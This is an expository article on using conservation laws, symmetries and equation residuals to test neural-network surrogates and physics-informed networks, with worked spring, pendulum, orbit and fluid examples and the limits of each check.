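# Conservation laws and known invariants as checks on AI-generated scientific models

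## What conservation laws and symmetries can test

Conservation laws and symmetries are among the few statements in science that hold whatever the details of a system. The total energy of an isolated system stays the same, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. Physicists have long used such facts to catch mistakes in their own calculations, and can now use them to check AI-generated scientific models, including neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, next week's weather or the shape of a protein, and language models that write formulas and simulation code. Many of these models are surrogates (also called emulators), which are trained to replace a slower physics simulation and produce results far faster than anyone can compare them with experiment.

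Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A test needs an oracle, a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect, and many programs have none. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to 1978 and collect 694 publications on the subject. A surrogate for the air flow around a new wing is a clear case, because nobody would have trained it if the right answer were quick to compute. The usual response is to hold back some simulated cases and measure the surrogate's average error on them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, call this necessary but incomplete, since a model with an acceptable average error may still break relations that every physical flow obeys.

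A known law serves as a partial oracle because it lets someone who lacks the right answer check whether a given answer has a property that the right one must have. For example, many ocean models build on old code that nobody tests systematically, and the right answer for a specific run is often impossible to obtain. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) therefore proposes turning the symmetries of ocean physics into tests that compare several runs of the same program.

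### Invariants, conservation laws and symmetries

An invariant is a quantity or property that must stay the same under some process or transformation. A conservation law states that a quantity in a closed system does not change, or changes only by what crosses the boundary. For something spread through space, such as mass or electric charge, physicists write the law as a continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·j = 0

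Here ρ is the amount per unit volume, j is the flux (the amount that crosses a unit area per unit time), and ∇·j is the net outflow from a point. The equation rules out both a change in the total and mass that vanishes in one place and reappears in another without travelling between them.

Summing the continuity equation over a whole region, such as a lake, gives a budget in which the change in storage equals inflow minus outflow. The budget closes if the two sides agree, and the difference between them is called the residual. Any other equation also has a residual, which is the difference between its two sides when a model's output is substituted into it.

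A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the laws of a system unchanged, such as turning the whole experiment, starting it an hour later or swapping the labels of two identical atoms. The matching property of a model f is equivariance:

f(gx) = g f(x)

A model f is equivariant under a transformation g if transforming the input x and then applying the model gives the same result as applying the model and then transforming its output. For example, if a water molecule is rotated by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms must rotate by 90 degrees too. The molecule's energy is a single number without a direction, so rotation must leave it unchanged. This special case, f(gx) = f(x), is called invariance.

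Emmy Noether connected symmetries with conservation laws in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918). *The Noether theorems in context* (2020) recounts that she was then working on difficulties in interpreting the conservation laws of general relativity. Her theorem concerns the action, a number that physicists assign to every possible path of a system and use to derive the path the system takes. For every continuous transformation that leaves the action unchanged, some quantity stays constant as the system moves. Energy stays constant if it makes no difference when an experiment starts, momentum if it makes no difference where the experiment stands, and angular momentum if it makes no difference which way the experiment faces.

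Building a symmetry into a neural network does not guarantee the corresponding conservation law. Noether's theorem covers only continuous transformations, so a mirror reflection yields no conserved quantity of this kind. The theorem also requires an action. A spring with friction obeys the same equation at all times, yet it loses energy. Similarly, a neural network that applies the same rule at every time step can predict motion whose energy drifts.

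### Four ways to use a law

A modeller can build a law into the network's design, use it during training, apply it to the network's output, or bring it in only when the model is finished.

The loosest method adds a penalty for breaking the law to the loss, the number that training drives down. The loss is then the error on the data plus λ times the squared residual of the law, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is a soft constraint, so the trained model may still break the law, usually by a little, and small breaches can add up. Stochastic Lifestyle's blog post *Machine learning with hard constraints* shows this in a network that learned the motion of a mass on a spring under a penalty for changes in energy. The true motion traces a circle in the plane of position and velocity, but the network's path gains energy on each lap and spirals outward until it leaves the range of the training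 data and diverges. Raising λ penalizes breaches more heavily, but a very large penalty often makes training unstable or inefficient, as *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* (2025) points out.

A hard constraint makes every output obey the law exactly, and it can be built into the architecture. For instance, a network that must respect a change of units can predict the ratio of two energies, and a fixed multiplication at the end restores the units. The result then scales correctly whatever the network has learned. However, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a hard constraint that encodes the wrong invariant biases a model in ways that a soft penalty would not. For example, a network designed to keep energy constant cannot represent a spring with friction.

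A corrector is a hard constraint applied after the network, a fixed procedure that rescales or shifts the raw output until the law holds. If the predicted amounts must add up to 100 but add up to 96, the corrector multiplies each by 100/96. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes a more general version, which treats all the outputs that satisfy the law as a surface and moves the raw output to the nearest point on it. *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* contains a proof that, in principle, adding its corrector does not reduce a network's ability to fit data that obey the law.

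*Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering* (2025) classifies projections of this kind as hard constraints, and adds a class of hybrid models that combine known equations with learned parts. For checking, it is useful to separate correctors from hard constraints, because a corrector leaves a raw output that someone can still inspect.

Finally, a modeller can leave the law out of the model and use it only to check the finished output. This check is independent because the model was neither built nor trained to satisfy the law. It loses much of its value once the law is part of the model. For example, *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) describes a climate emulator whose corrector concealed a worsening rainfall prediction.

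### What a failure and a pass mean

If every correct output must obey a law, we don't need to know the right answer to reject an output that breaks it. This check works only when the law applies to the case. Li and colleagues tested surrogates for two kinds of flow. In water-like flow past a cylinder, the fluid's density stays constant, so its velocity field should have no net outflow anywhere. In fast air flow around a wing section, the density varied by a median factor of 2.25, so even the correct velocity field breaks this rule, and breaking it doesn't show that a surrogate is wrong.

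The tester must also be able to measure the violation. On the cylinder's coarse mesh, the standard formula for net outflow gave values well away from zero even for the reference simulation, so a tolerance tighter than the formula's error would have failed both the reference and the surrogate. Li and colleagues therefore compared the surrogate's residual with the reference's instead of scoring the surrogate on absolute conservation of mass.

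Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct output, and sound if it accepts only correct ones. A law that applies to the case is a complete oracle but usually a very unsound one, because every correct output obeys it and so do many wrong ones. In *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark for models of water in river basins, none of the models failed the long-term water budget test, yet one simulated 363 mm of water stored in a 320 mm soil profile.

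A check misses errors that leave the tested quantity unchanged. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the software around their cylinder surrogate, including a missing inflow and two swapped velocity components, and ran three checks. The first renumbered the points of the mesh, which should make no difference to the flow. The network's design guarantees this property, so the discrepancy was exactly zero and the check flagged none of the faults. Such a check could reveal a bug in the code that reads the mesh, but not a badly trained network. A check on net outflow and one on mirror symmetry together caught five faults, but neither caught a fault that doubled every output. Li and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so these counts don't estimate how many real mistakes such checks would find.

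Building a law into a model can still make it much more accurate on the kinds of change the law covers. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, trained small networks to predict an energy gap in a textbook model of two electrons on two sites. The gap depends on two energies, one for hopping between the sites and one for the repulsion between the electrons. If both energies are multiplied by the same factor, the gap must be too. An ordinary network had a median error of 0.14 percent on cases like its training data and 52.3 percent when the overall energy scale was much larger. A network with the scaling rule built in stayed at 0.077 percent after the same change, and obeyed the rule to within rounding error. Nee and colleagues then kept the energy scale in its old range and moved the ratio of the two energies outside its training range. The scaling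 rule does not constrain how the gap depends on that ratio, and the errors were 8.7 percent with the rule and 9.8 percent without it. The network with the rule built in would still have passed a test of the scaling rule perfectly.

*Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) explains that an accurate emulator seldom respects conservation laws automatically, because processes with different conserved quantities can generate the same data. *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026) gives an example from structures that diffract electromagnetic waves without absorbing them. Networks with energy conservation built in satisfied it to within about one part in a million, while unconstrained networks could have low prediction error and still violate it significantly.

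A violation of energy conservation can be small in absolute terms even when the ratio used to report it is very large. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a student project with one training run per setting, describes a generative network trained on a spring of stiffness 10. The network's predicted paths had a mean squared error of 0.0064, and their energy fluctuated 23,000 times as much as the true paths' energy. The ratio is so large because the true fluctuation is little more than rounding error. The predicted energy varied by about 0.025, or half a percent for a spring with an energy of 5.

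### A spring with the right energy in the wrong place

The gap between obeying a law and being right is easy to see in a case small enough to work by hand. A mass m = 1 hangs on a spring of stiffness k = 10, free of friction. Someone pulls it out to x = 1 and lets go. Its true frequency is √(k/m) = 3.162 radians per second, so its position is cos(3.162t) and its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx² = 5.

Suppose a learned model returns x = cos(3.3t) and v = −3.162 sin(3.3t). The energy formula then gives 5 sin²(3.3t) + 5 cos²(3.3t), which is exactly 5 at all times, so the model passes the energy check however long it runs. Yet at t = 10 it places the mass at about −0.01, near the middle of its swing, when the mass is really at 0.98, with the spring almost fully stretched.

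Another way to expose the error is to compare the model's velocities with the rate of change of its positions. The rate of change of cos(3.3t) is −3.3 sin(3.3t), and the velocity the model returns is 4.2 percent too small to match. This check doesn't require knowing the true motion. Subtracting the position 0.01 seconds before each moment from the position 0.01 seconds after it, then dividing by the 0.02 seconds between them, gives the velocity to about 0.02 percent, which is accurate enough to detect a 4.2 percent error.

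Correcting only the velocity does not help, because the energy check then fails, as the third row of the table shows.

| Output | Energy | Is v the derivative of x? | x at t = 10 | x at t = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True motion | 5 | yes | 0.98 | −0.97 |
| x = cos(3.3t), v = −3.162 sin(3.3t) | 5 | no | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| x = cos(3.3t), v = −3.3 sin(3.3t) | varies from 5 to 5.45 | yes | −0.01 | 0.17 |
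| x = 1, v = 0 | 5 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A mass that never moves from x = 1, where the spring is stretched, passes both checks and even agrees well with a measurement at t = 10. If v is the derivative of x, the energy changes at the rate v(dv/dt + 10x). This rate is zero when the mass obeys Newton's law, dv/dt = −10x, but also when v is zero, so only a check of Newton's law itself rules out the motionless mass.

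The wrong frequency in the example illustrates a general result. In *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, Tupper proves a lemma about frictionless systems with a single position and momentum. Suppose a rule advances such a system by one time step, conserves its energy, and preserves area in the plane of position and momentum, as the true motion does. Under mild conditions, on any one energy level, the rule must then give the exact motion with time multiplied by a constant. The path is correct, but the timing can be wrong, as in the spring example, where the motion runs 4.4 percent fast. A hard constraint on energy allows the same error, since it keeps the motion on the circle without fixing its speed.

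Astronomers who simulate star clusters commonly judge accuracy by energy and angular momentum, but *Computational Methods for Collisional Stellar Systems* (2023) acknowledges that these totals do not show how accurate the individual trajectories are. Whether this matters depends on the question. In the three-body experiments of *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations* (2014), keeping energy errors within 10 percent was enough to remove the biases from the statistics of many runs. Individual runs could still be wrong. Where the correct solution gave a pair of stars an orbital eccentricity of 0.6, a run that had diverged could give any value from 0 to 1.

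A check can be sufficient if it covers the full equation of motion and the starting values. For a system like the spring, zero residual everywhere and correct starting values leave only one solution, and a small residual can put a bound on the error. Nee and colleagues derive such a bound for a heavily damped oscillator. In one case, a simplified formula misses the true position by at most 0.040, and the residual guarantees an error below 0.095 without using the true solution. Even a sufficient check covers only the quantity for which someone has derived a bound. Here that quantity is position, and the same formula starts with a velocity of −1 where the true velocity is 0.

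### Exact laws, missing terms and mere regularities

In the examples so far, the laws have been exact and every term has been available. Energy conservation and rotational symmetry always hold in a simulated spring or an isolated molecule, so a tester can set the tolerance close to the computer's rounding error. Any larger residual points to an error in the model or the numerical method.

Conservation laws are just as exact in many real systems as in simulations, but nobody measures all of the terms. Water that falls on a river basin must leave by the river, evaporate, seep away underground or stay in the soil. Gauges measure rain and river flow reasonably well, but evaporation and seepage are mostly estimated. If the water budget does not close, the cause may be a bad model or a missing measurement, and the residual alone is not enough to distinguish them. Model outputs can have similar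 gaps. *HydroTuring* leaves some of its tests unscored because the models do not report the variables that the budget needs.

Other rules are only regularities. A battery's capacity, for example, falls with age but can recover a little after a rest. A prediction that breaks such a rule is suspect but may still be correct. The label "physically consistent" often obscures this difference. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that predict wear and failure in machines, found no shared definition of the term. Some authors used it for conservation laws, some for trends such as wear that never reverses, and some for permitted ranges such as a battery charge between 0 and 1. The review also warns that enforcing only part of the physics can be misleading once the omitted part becomes dominant.

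These checks are strongest for models of simulated springs, idealised fluids and the forces between atoms, where the laws hold exactly and a single clear violation shows that the model is wrong. They are weaker for chemical reactions, the atmosphere and river basins, where matter obeys exact balances but the available records often omit a by-product or a flow of water. They are weaker still in cell biology. Atoms must balance in a cell's metabolism, but much of what a model of gene expression predicts is not subject to any exact law.

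## Learned models of pendulums, springs and orbits

Pendulums, springs and planets are useful test cases because physicists know their equations exactly. Researchers can compute the correct motion, compare it with a model's prediction, and see whether an energy check would have found the same errors. Most of the systems below are simulated and free of friction, so energy conservation holds exactly.

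### Networks that conserve a learned energy

An ordinary network for this task takes a system's position q and momentum p (mass times velocity, for a simple mass) and outputs how fast each is changing. A numerical solver then uses these rates to compute the system's path over time. The design doesn't link the two rates to an energy, so small errors accumulate and the energy drifts.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, changed what the network outputs. Their network returns a single number H(q,p), and its derivatives give the rates through Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics:

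dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a spring, the true energy is H = p²/2m + kq²/2, and Hamilton's equations give the velocity p/m and the force −kq. Training uses no energy values. It adjusts the network until the rates of change computed from the derivatives of its learned H match those in the data.

The learned H cannot change along the path that the network predicts, because the chain rule gives

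dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The two terms cancel for any function H, even one given by an untrained network. This hard constraint is exact except for the solver's error, so checking that the learned H stays constant doesn't show how well the network was trained.

The learned H need not be the true energy. Suppose a network trained on the earlier spring learns a stiffness of 10.89 instead of 10. Its own H stays at 5.445 forever, but it predicts the motion x = cos(3.3t) from the earlier example, whose true energy varies between 5 and 5.445. Only a check that uses the true energy formula shows the error.

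In tests on a simulated spring and a simulated pendulum, the Hamiltonian network fitted individual data points about as well as an ordinary network but stayed much closer to the true energy when run forward in time. For two bodies orbiting each other, its energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's. Both networks eventually predicted the wrong positions for the bodies, though the Hamiltonian network's errors grew more slowly and its total energy remained stable even as its orbit became wrong. Greydanus and colleagues also used measurements of a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction, but the network incorrectly kept the energy roughly constant.

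A Hamiltonian network also needs the right momentum. In a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from another, the momentum in Hamilton's equations is a complicated function of both angles and their rates of change. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) describes a Hamiltonian network that received only the angles and these rates. It learned a motion that conserves some H, "but not the right one". Such a network can do worse than an ordinary one.

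*Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by instead learning the Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities from which the accelerations follow. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later version with 79.1 percent lower error on the double pendulum. Quite different Lagrangians can describe the same motion, so accurate predictions don't prove that a network has found the textbook one, although in this case it did, up to a constant factor.

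### Which built-in assumption helped

It was natural to credit energy conservation for the success of Hamiltonian networks. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, pointed out that the design contains four assumptions at once, and tested them separately:

- the network predicts rates of change instead of the next state
- position changes only through velocity, so forces act on the velocity alone
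- the learned energy stays constant
- the motion is symplectic, which for a single position and momentum means that it preserves area in the plane of the two

Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion of chains of pendulums and of pendulums made of springs better than ordinary networks did, in runs 20 times as long as the training examples. But when a Hamiltonian and an ordinary network had the same error in predicted motion, both violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. The better energy conservation that Greydanus and colleagues had seen may therefore have resulted from better predictions rather than caused them.

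This can happen because training compares only the slopes of H with the data, not its values. If the slopes are wrong by at most δ, the gap between the learned and the true energy can differ between two states by up to δ times the distance between them. In a small region, this limits how much the true energy can change, as with the spring whose energy swings between 5 and 5.445 but never drifts. In the pendulum runs, no such limit was visible, and the energy error of both kinds of network grew roughly in proportion to time.

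Gruver and colleagues found that penalizing an ordinary network for violating area preservation barely improved its long-run predictions, so area preservation didn't explain the gains either. The assumption about velocity helped most. An ordinary network that learned only the acceleration, with the rate of change of position fixed as the velocity, came close to the Hamiltonian networks and matched them on the spring pendulums. The Hamiltonian networks still did better on pendulum chains described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the acceleration and so is easier to learn.

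The assumption that helped most is the same relation that earlier showed the spring model was false, so a network with this relation built in cannot fail that check.

The velocity assumption also holds when energy is not conserved. When drag was added to the pendulums, the simpler network performed about as well as a Hamiltonian network with extra terms for friction. On simulated walking robots, which touch the ground and have motors, Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary networks.

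Gruver and colleagues also derived a bound on energy error that shows the limits of energy checks for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If a network's rates of change are wrong by a small fixed amount and the motion stays in a bounded region, its energy error grows at most in proportion to time, while its position error can grow exponentially. A model of a double pendulum can therefore get the positions of the arms badly wrong long before its energy error becomes noticeable.

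### An energy spread 36,000 times too large

In their student project, Bukowski and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a simulated pendulum. The model generates each small change of state by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its predicted paths had a mean squared error of 0.00034, yet their energy varied 36,000 times as much over time as the energy of the true paths. This was even with a soft correction, which nudged the state after each step to move an energy learned by another network back towards its starting value.

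As with the spring, the ratio is so large because the energy of the true paths varied only by numerical noise, here 0.00000063. The variation in the predicted energy was 0.023 (one standard deviation). The pendulum's energy is

E = ½ω² − 9.81 cos θ

where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. At the start of the runs it lies between about −10 and 4.5, so 0.023 is about 0.2 percent of the typical scale.

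An energy error of this size would also be expected from the error in the motion. The square root of 0.00034 is about 0.018. If that is in radians, an angle error of this size in a pendulum at 45 degrees changes its energy by about 0.13, several times the reported variation. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that prediction accuracy and conservation are separate measures of quality. In this case, though, the energy check showed nothing that the comparison with the true path had not already shown, but it can be used without knowing the true path.

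The runs lasted only one second, about half the pendulum's period for small swings. If the energy was fluctuating around the right value, the error might stay at 0.2 percent. If it was drifting steadily, a standard deviation of 0.023 corresponds to a change of about 0.08 per second, and the energy would be off by about 10 after two minutes. A plot of energy against time over a longer run would show which was happening, and would be more useful than the ratio.

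### Learning a conserved quantity from data

The checks described so far need a formula for the energy, which may not exist for an unfamiliar system. Several groups have therefore tried to learn a conserved quantity from recorded motion, hoping to use it to check other models.

The usual method trains a network f that maps the system's state to a single number, and penalizes any change in that number from one time step to the next. A network that always outputs the same number would avoid this penalty entirely, so the method adds a second penalty if f has nearly the same value on every path.

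These requirements don't single out the energy. If energy is conserved, so is its square, and so is any other function of it. Many systems have several unrelated conserved quantities as well. A ball thrown without air resistance keeps its energy, its horizontal velocity v_x, and also

x + v_x v_y / g

where x is its horizontal position, v_y its upward velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. This is the horizontal position of the top of its arc, which is the same whichever moment of the flight one computes it from. A network that returned any of the three, or a mixture, would have found a genuine invariant.

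Bukowski and colleagues used R² to measure how well such a network's output matched the true energy. R² is 1 when the output matches the energy up to scale and shift, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. R² was 0.711 for the thrown ball, 0.00056 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. They take this as evidence that many conserved quantities besides the energy satisfy the training objective.

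That explanation fits the ball better than the other two systems. The state of a pendulum or a spring has only two numbers, so every smooth quantity conserved throughout the tested range is a function of the energy. Such a function could have an R² near zero if it rose and fell as the energy increased, but the network may instead have learned something that isn't conserved. The penalty applies to the change per step, so a quantity that drifts from 0 to 1 over a run's 200 steps changes by only 0.005 per step, which gives a squared penalty of 0.000025. Measuring the change over whole runs would distinguish these explanations.

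When training also used the true energy at the start of each run, R² rose to at least 0.996 for all three systems. But someone who can supply those values already has the energy formula and doesn't need to learn it.

A learned invariant may also fail outside the region that the training data cover. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the flow-box theorem, a classical result. If d numbers describe the state of a system, then near any state that isn't at rest there are d − 1 independent conserved quantities, whether or not the system has a conservation law in the usual sense. For example, two cups of coffee that cool at the same rate both lose energy, but the ratio of their temperatures above room temperature stays constant. This ratio is a valid invariant while both cups are hot, but it becomes 0/0 when both reach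 room temperature, and no smooth version of it works for every pair of temperatures.

Adriazola and colleagues find these quantities one at a time, penalizing each new one if it depends on those already found. They then repeat the search over larger and larger regions and count how many quantities are still conserved. In their experiments, the count began at d − 1 and fell towards the number of laws that hold everywhere. A quantity learned in one region is therefore a risky check for a model used in another, because a correct prediction could fail to conserve it.

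Some methods also report laws that don't exist. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, tries to prevent this with two filters. A candidate formula must vary by less than 1 percent along a path, and its average must differ between paths by at least ten times as much as the formula varies within one. Without the second filter, the method accepted a false law for the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables. The formula varied by only 0.028 percent along each path, but it also had almost the same value on every path.

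Ray reports that the method found a conservation law in all four test systems classed as having one and in none of the five classed as having none. At least two of those five do have one. The double pendulum in the test has no friction, so its energy is conserved, and the Lagrangian network of Cranmer and colleagues had already conserved it closely. The restricted three-body problem, in which a light object moves near the Earth and Moon, has a well-known invariant called the Jacobi constant. The method missed both laws, and the benchmark counted these misses as correct rejections.

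The law accepted for two masses connected by three springs is also doubtful. Ray describes the best formula as a logarithmic function of the sum of the momenta. That sum changes as the outer springs push and pull on the masses, so no non-constant function of it alone can be conserved. The method also uses different techniques for different systems, including a set of logarithmic terms for a predator-prey model whose invariant is known to contain logarithms. A perfect score on these nine systems is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a system whose invariant is unknown.

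### Accurate orbits without Newton's force law

A model can also predict motion accurately without learning the law that produces it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

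They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further on a small number of true forces and asked it to predict the rest. For the planets of our solar system, its predictions were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find the force law its predictions implied. Five samples gave five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't depend on distance.

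The search could find the right law. It returned Newton's formula for all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. In a separate test, they trained the transformer further on 100 small artificial datasets, each based on a simple function of the true state. The resulting models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

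These tests did not use a conservation law, and checking one would probably have missed the problem. Nearly exact positions imply nearly the right energy and angular momentum, whatever calculation produced them. The failure appeared only when Vafa and colleagues gave the model a new task that the law governing the motion should have made easy.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that details of the design are the cause. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the inputs, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the numbers inside the network.

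When the network had only the last two positions, the force was recoverable from it with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions give an approximate velocity, and predicting how that velocity will change requires the force. With 100 past positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but the shape of the orbit was recoverable at about 0.998. This included the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, a conserved quantity that points towards the planet's closest approach to its star. The network with 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses.

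The network given more positions also made better predictions. A network can therefore represent a conserved quantity almost perfectly and predict orbits well while representing the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues expect such a network to do worse on orbits unlike its training data, but their experiments don't test this.

Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. One way to test this is to change a physical input and check whether the output changes as the law requires. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) does this for a network that predicts radar signals from a walking person's movements. The test scales the person's speed towards or away from the radar and checks whether the predicted frequency shift scales by the same factor, as the Doppler law requires. This requires knowing the law, but doesn't require a radar measurement of the altered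 walk.

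## Neural networks that solve fluid equations

A fluid has a velocity and a pressure at every point, so its laws are partial differential equations, which relate changes over time to differences across space. Some neural networks train directly on such an equation and need no example solutions. Others, called surrogates, learn from the output of conventional simulations. The residual measures how far a network's output is from satisfying the equation, and for networks trained on the equation it can sometimes prove that an answer is right. The checks available for surrogates mostly catch particular kinds of error.

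### Training on the equation itself

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position x and a time t and returns the value of the solution there. A simple test case is a wave that moves to the right at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Suppose that x runs from 0 to 2π, that the two ends join up, and that the wave starts as sin(x). The exact solution is sin(x − βt). A PINN v(x,t) looks for it by minimizing the loss

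L = mean of (∂v/∂t + β ∂v/∂x)² + mean of (v(x,0) − sin x)² + mean of (v(0,t) − v(2π,t))²

The first mean averages the squared residual of the equation over many points inside the region. The second compares the network's output, v, with the starting wave, and the third compares the values of v at the two ends. If there are measurements, a further term adds the squared difference between them and v. Modellers usually give each term its own weight. The derivatives come from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the network, so they are exact up to rounding and need no grid.

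Every term in this loss is a soft constraint, and training can fail badly. In *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained PINNs on this wave. The networks handled slow waves, but at β = 30 the relative error was about 90 percent. With a curriculum that began with a slow wave and raised β in steps, the same network's error was about 2 percent. The network could therefore represent the right answer, but training without the curriculum failed to find it.

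The loss can fall sharply while the solution remains wrong. For example, the function v = (1 − t) sin(x − 30t) starts correctly but fades to zero at t = 1. Its residual is −sin(x − 30t), which has a mean square of 0.5. The stationary wave sin(x) has a mean squared residual of 450. Training that moved from the stationary wave to the fading one would reduce the loss by 99.9 percent but still give a completely wrong answer at t = 1.

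Later methods reduced this problem by making the network learn early times before late ones. Krishnapriyan and colleagues themselves tried training on successive short time intervals. In *Respecting Causality Is All You Need for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris (2022) gave the residual at late times almost no weight until the earlier residuals were small. With this weighting, PINNs solved several chaotic problems on which ordinary training had failed.

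### When a small residual means a small error

Training minimizes a PINN's residual, so the residual is not an independent check. It can still be conclusive, because, as with the spring, an equation with its starting and boundary values usually has only one solution. What is missing is a way to convert a small residual into a small error. Mathematicians call this a stability estimate, and in its simplest form it reads

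error ≤ C × residual

For the travelling wave, C = T. The error moves with the wave and accumulates the residual along the way, so if v starts correctly and its ends match, its root-mean-square error at time T is at most T times the largest root-mean-square residual. The fading wave reaches this limit exactly, since at T = 1 both the residual and the error are 0.71. This residual is large compared with the wave's height of 1. It looked small only next to the two terms of the equation, which can each be as large as 30 and nearly cancel.

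In a chaotic flow, C can grow exponentially. If small differences grow as e^(λt), the estimate becomes

C = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

With λ = 1, C is about 22,000 at T = 10 and 485 million at T = 20. A residual of one part in a million then guarantees an error below about 0.022 at T = 10, but only below about 485 at T = 20. The second bound is useless if the solution never exceeds 1. The network may still be accurate at T = 20, but we can't conclude that from its small residual.

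Shocks cause a different problem. Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid without pressure, is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

Fast parts of the wave catch up with slow parts, so the wave steepens. If it starts as −sin(x), its steepest slope is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The standard value of C depends on this slope, so it grows without limit as the shock forms.

When solutions can contain shocks, even a perfect conservation check can accept the wrong one. Suppose that in the inviscid Burgers equation u is 1 to the left of x = 0 and −1 to the right, so that fluid runs into the jump from both sides. The correct solution is a jump that stands still. If the signs are swapped, fluid runs away from the jump, and the correct solution spreads out into a smooth ramp. But a standing jump still satisfies the equation on each side, and it still conserves u because the flux, u²/2,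 is 1/2 on both sides. If a network smooths the jump slightly, the residual is also the same for both signs, because u ∂u/∂x does not change when u changes sign. Rejecting the false jump requires the entropy condition, which says that fluid on both sides must run into a shock.

### From a small residual to a proof

A small residual doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. The equation x² + 0.0001 = 0 has no real solution, yet x = 0 leaves a residual of only 0.0001. A proof needs to rule out such cases, and the usual method also works on a simple equation.

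Take x² = 2 and the guess 1.4, which leaves a residual of −0.04. Newton's method corrects a guess by dividing the residual by the slope, here 2.8. This suggests the rule

N(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8

Any number that N leaves unchanged solves the equation. N sends every number between 1.38 and 1.42 to a number between 1.4141 and 1.4143, and brings any two of them at least 70 times closer together. A rule that maps an interval into itself and shrinks all distances must leave exactly one number unchanged, so a true solution lies within 0.02 of the guess. The argument fails for x² + 0.0001 at x = 0 because the slope there is zero.

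For a fluid equation, a whole flow replaces the number x, and the linearized equation replaces the slope. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) describes this combination of a fixed-point argument and rigorous bounds on the linearization as a common way to validate a numerical approximation. The computer calculates in interval arithmetic, which represents every number by an upper and a lower limit, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. The proof does not depend on where the guess came from, so a neural network can supply it.

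### The search for unstable singularities

Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can develop infinite velocities or infinitely steep gradients in finite time, which is called a singularity, or blow-up. The question for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity.

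An ordinary simulation cannot follow a blow-up to the end, because the important region shrinks below any fixed grid. Researchers therefore look for flows that keep their shape as they shrink. For Burgers' equation, such a flow has the form

u(x,t) = (1 − t)^λ U(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

Substituting this removes time from the problem and leaves an equation for the fixed shape U:

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U) dU/dy = 0

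A smooth, nontrivial solution exists only for particular values of λ. At λ = 1/2 it is the curve y = −U − U³, whose slope of −1 at the centre corresponds to a slope of −1/(1 − t) in the original flow. The search can also settle on the trivial solution U = 0, which satisfies the equation exactly for every λ, much as the motionless spring passed the energy check.

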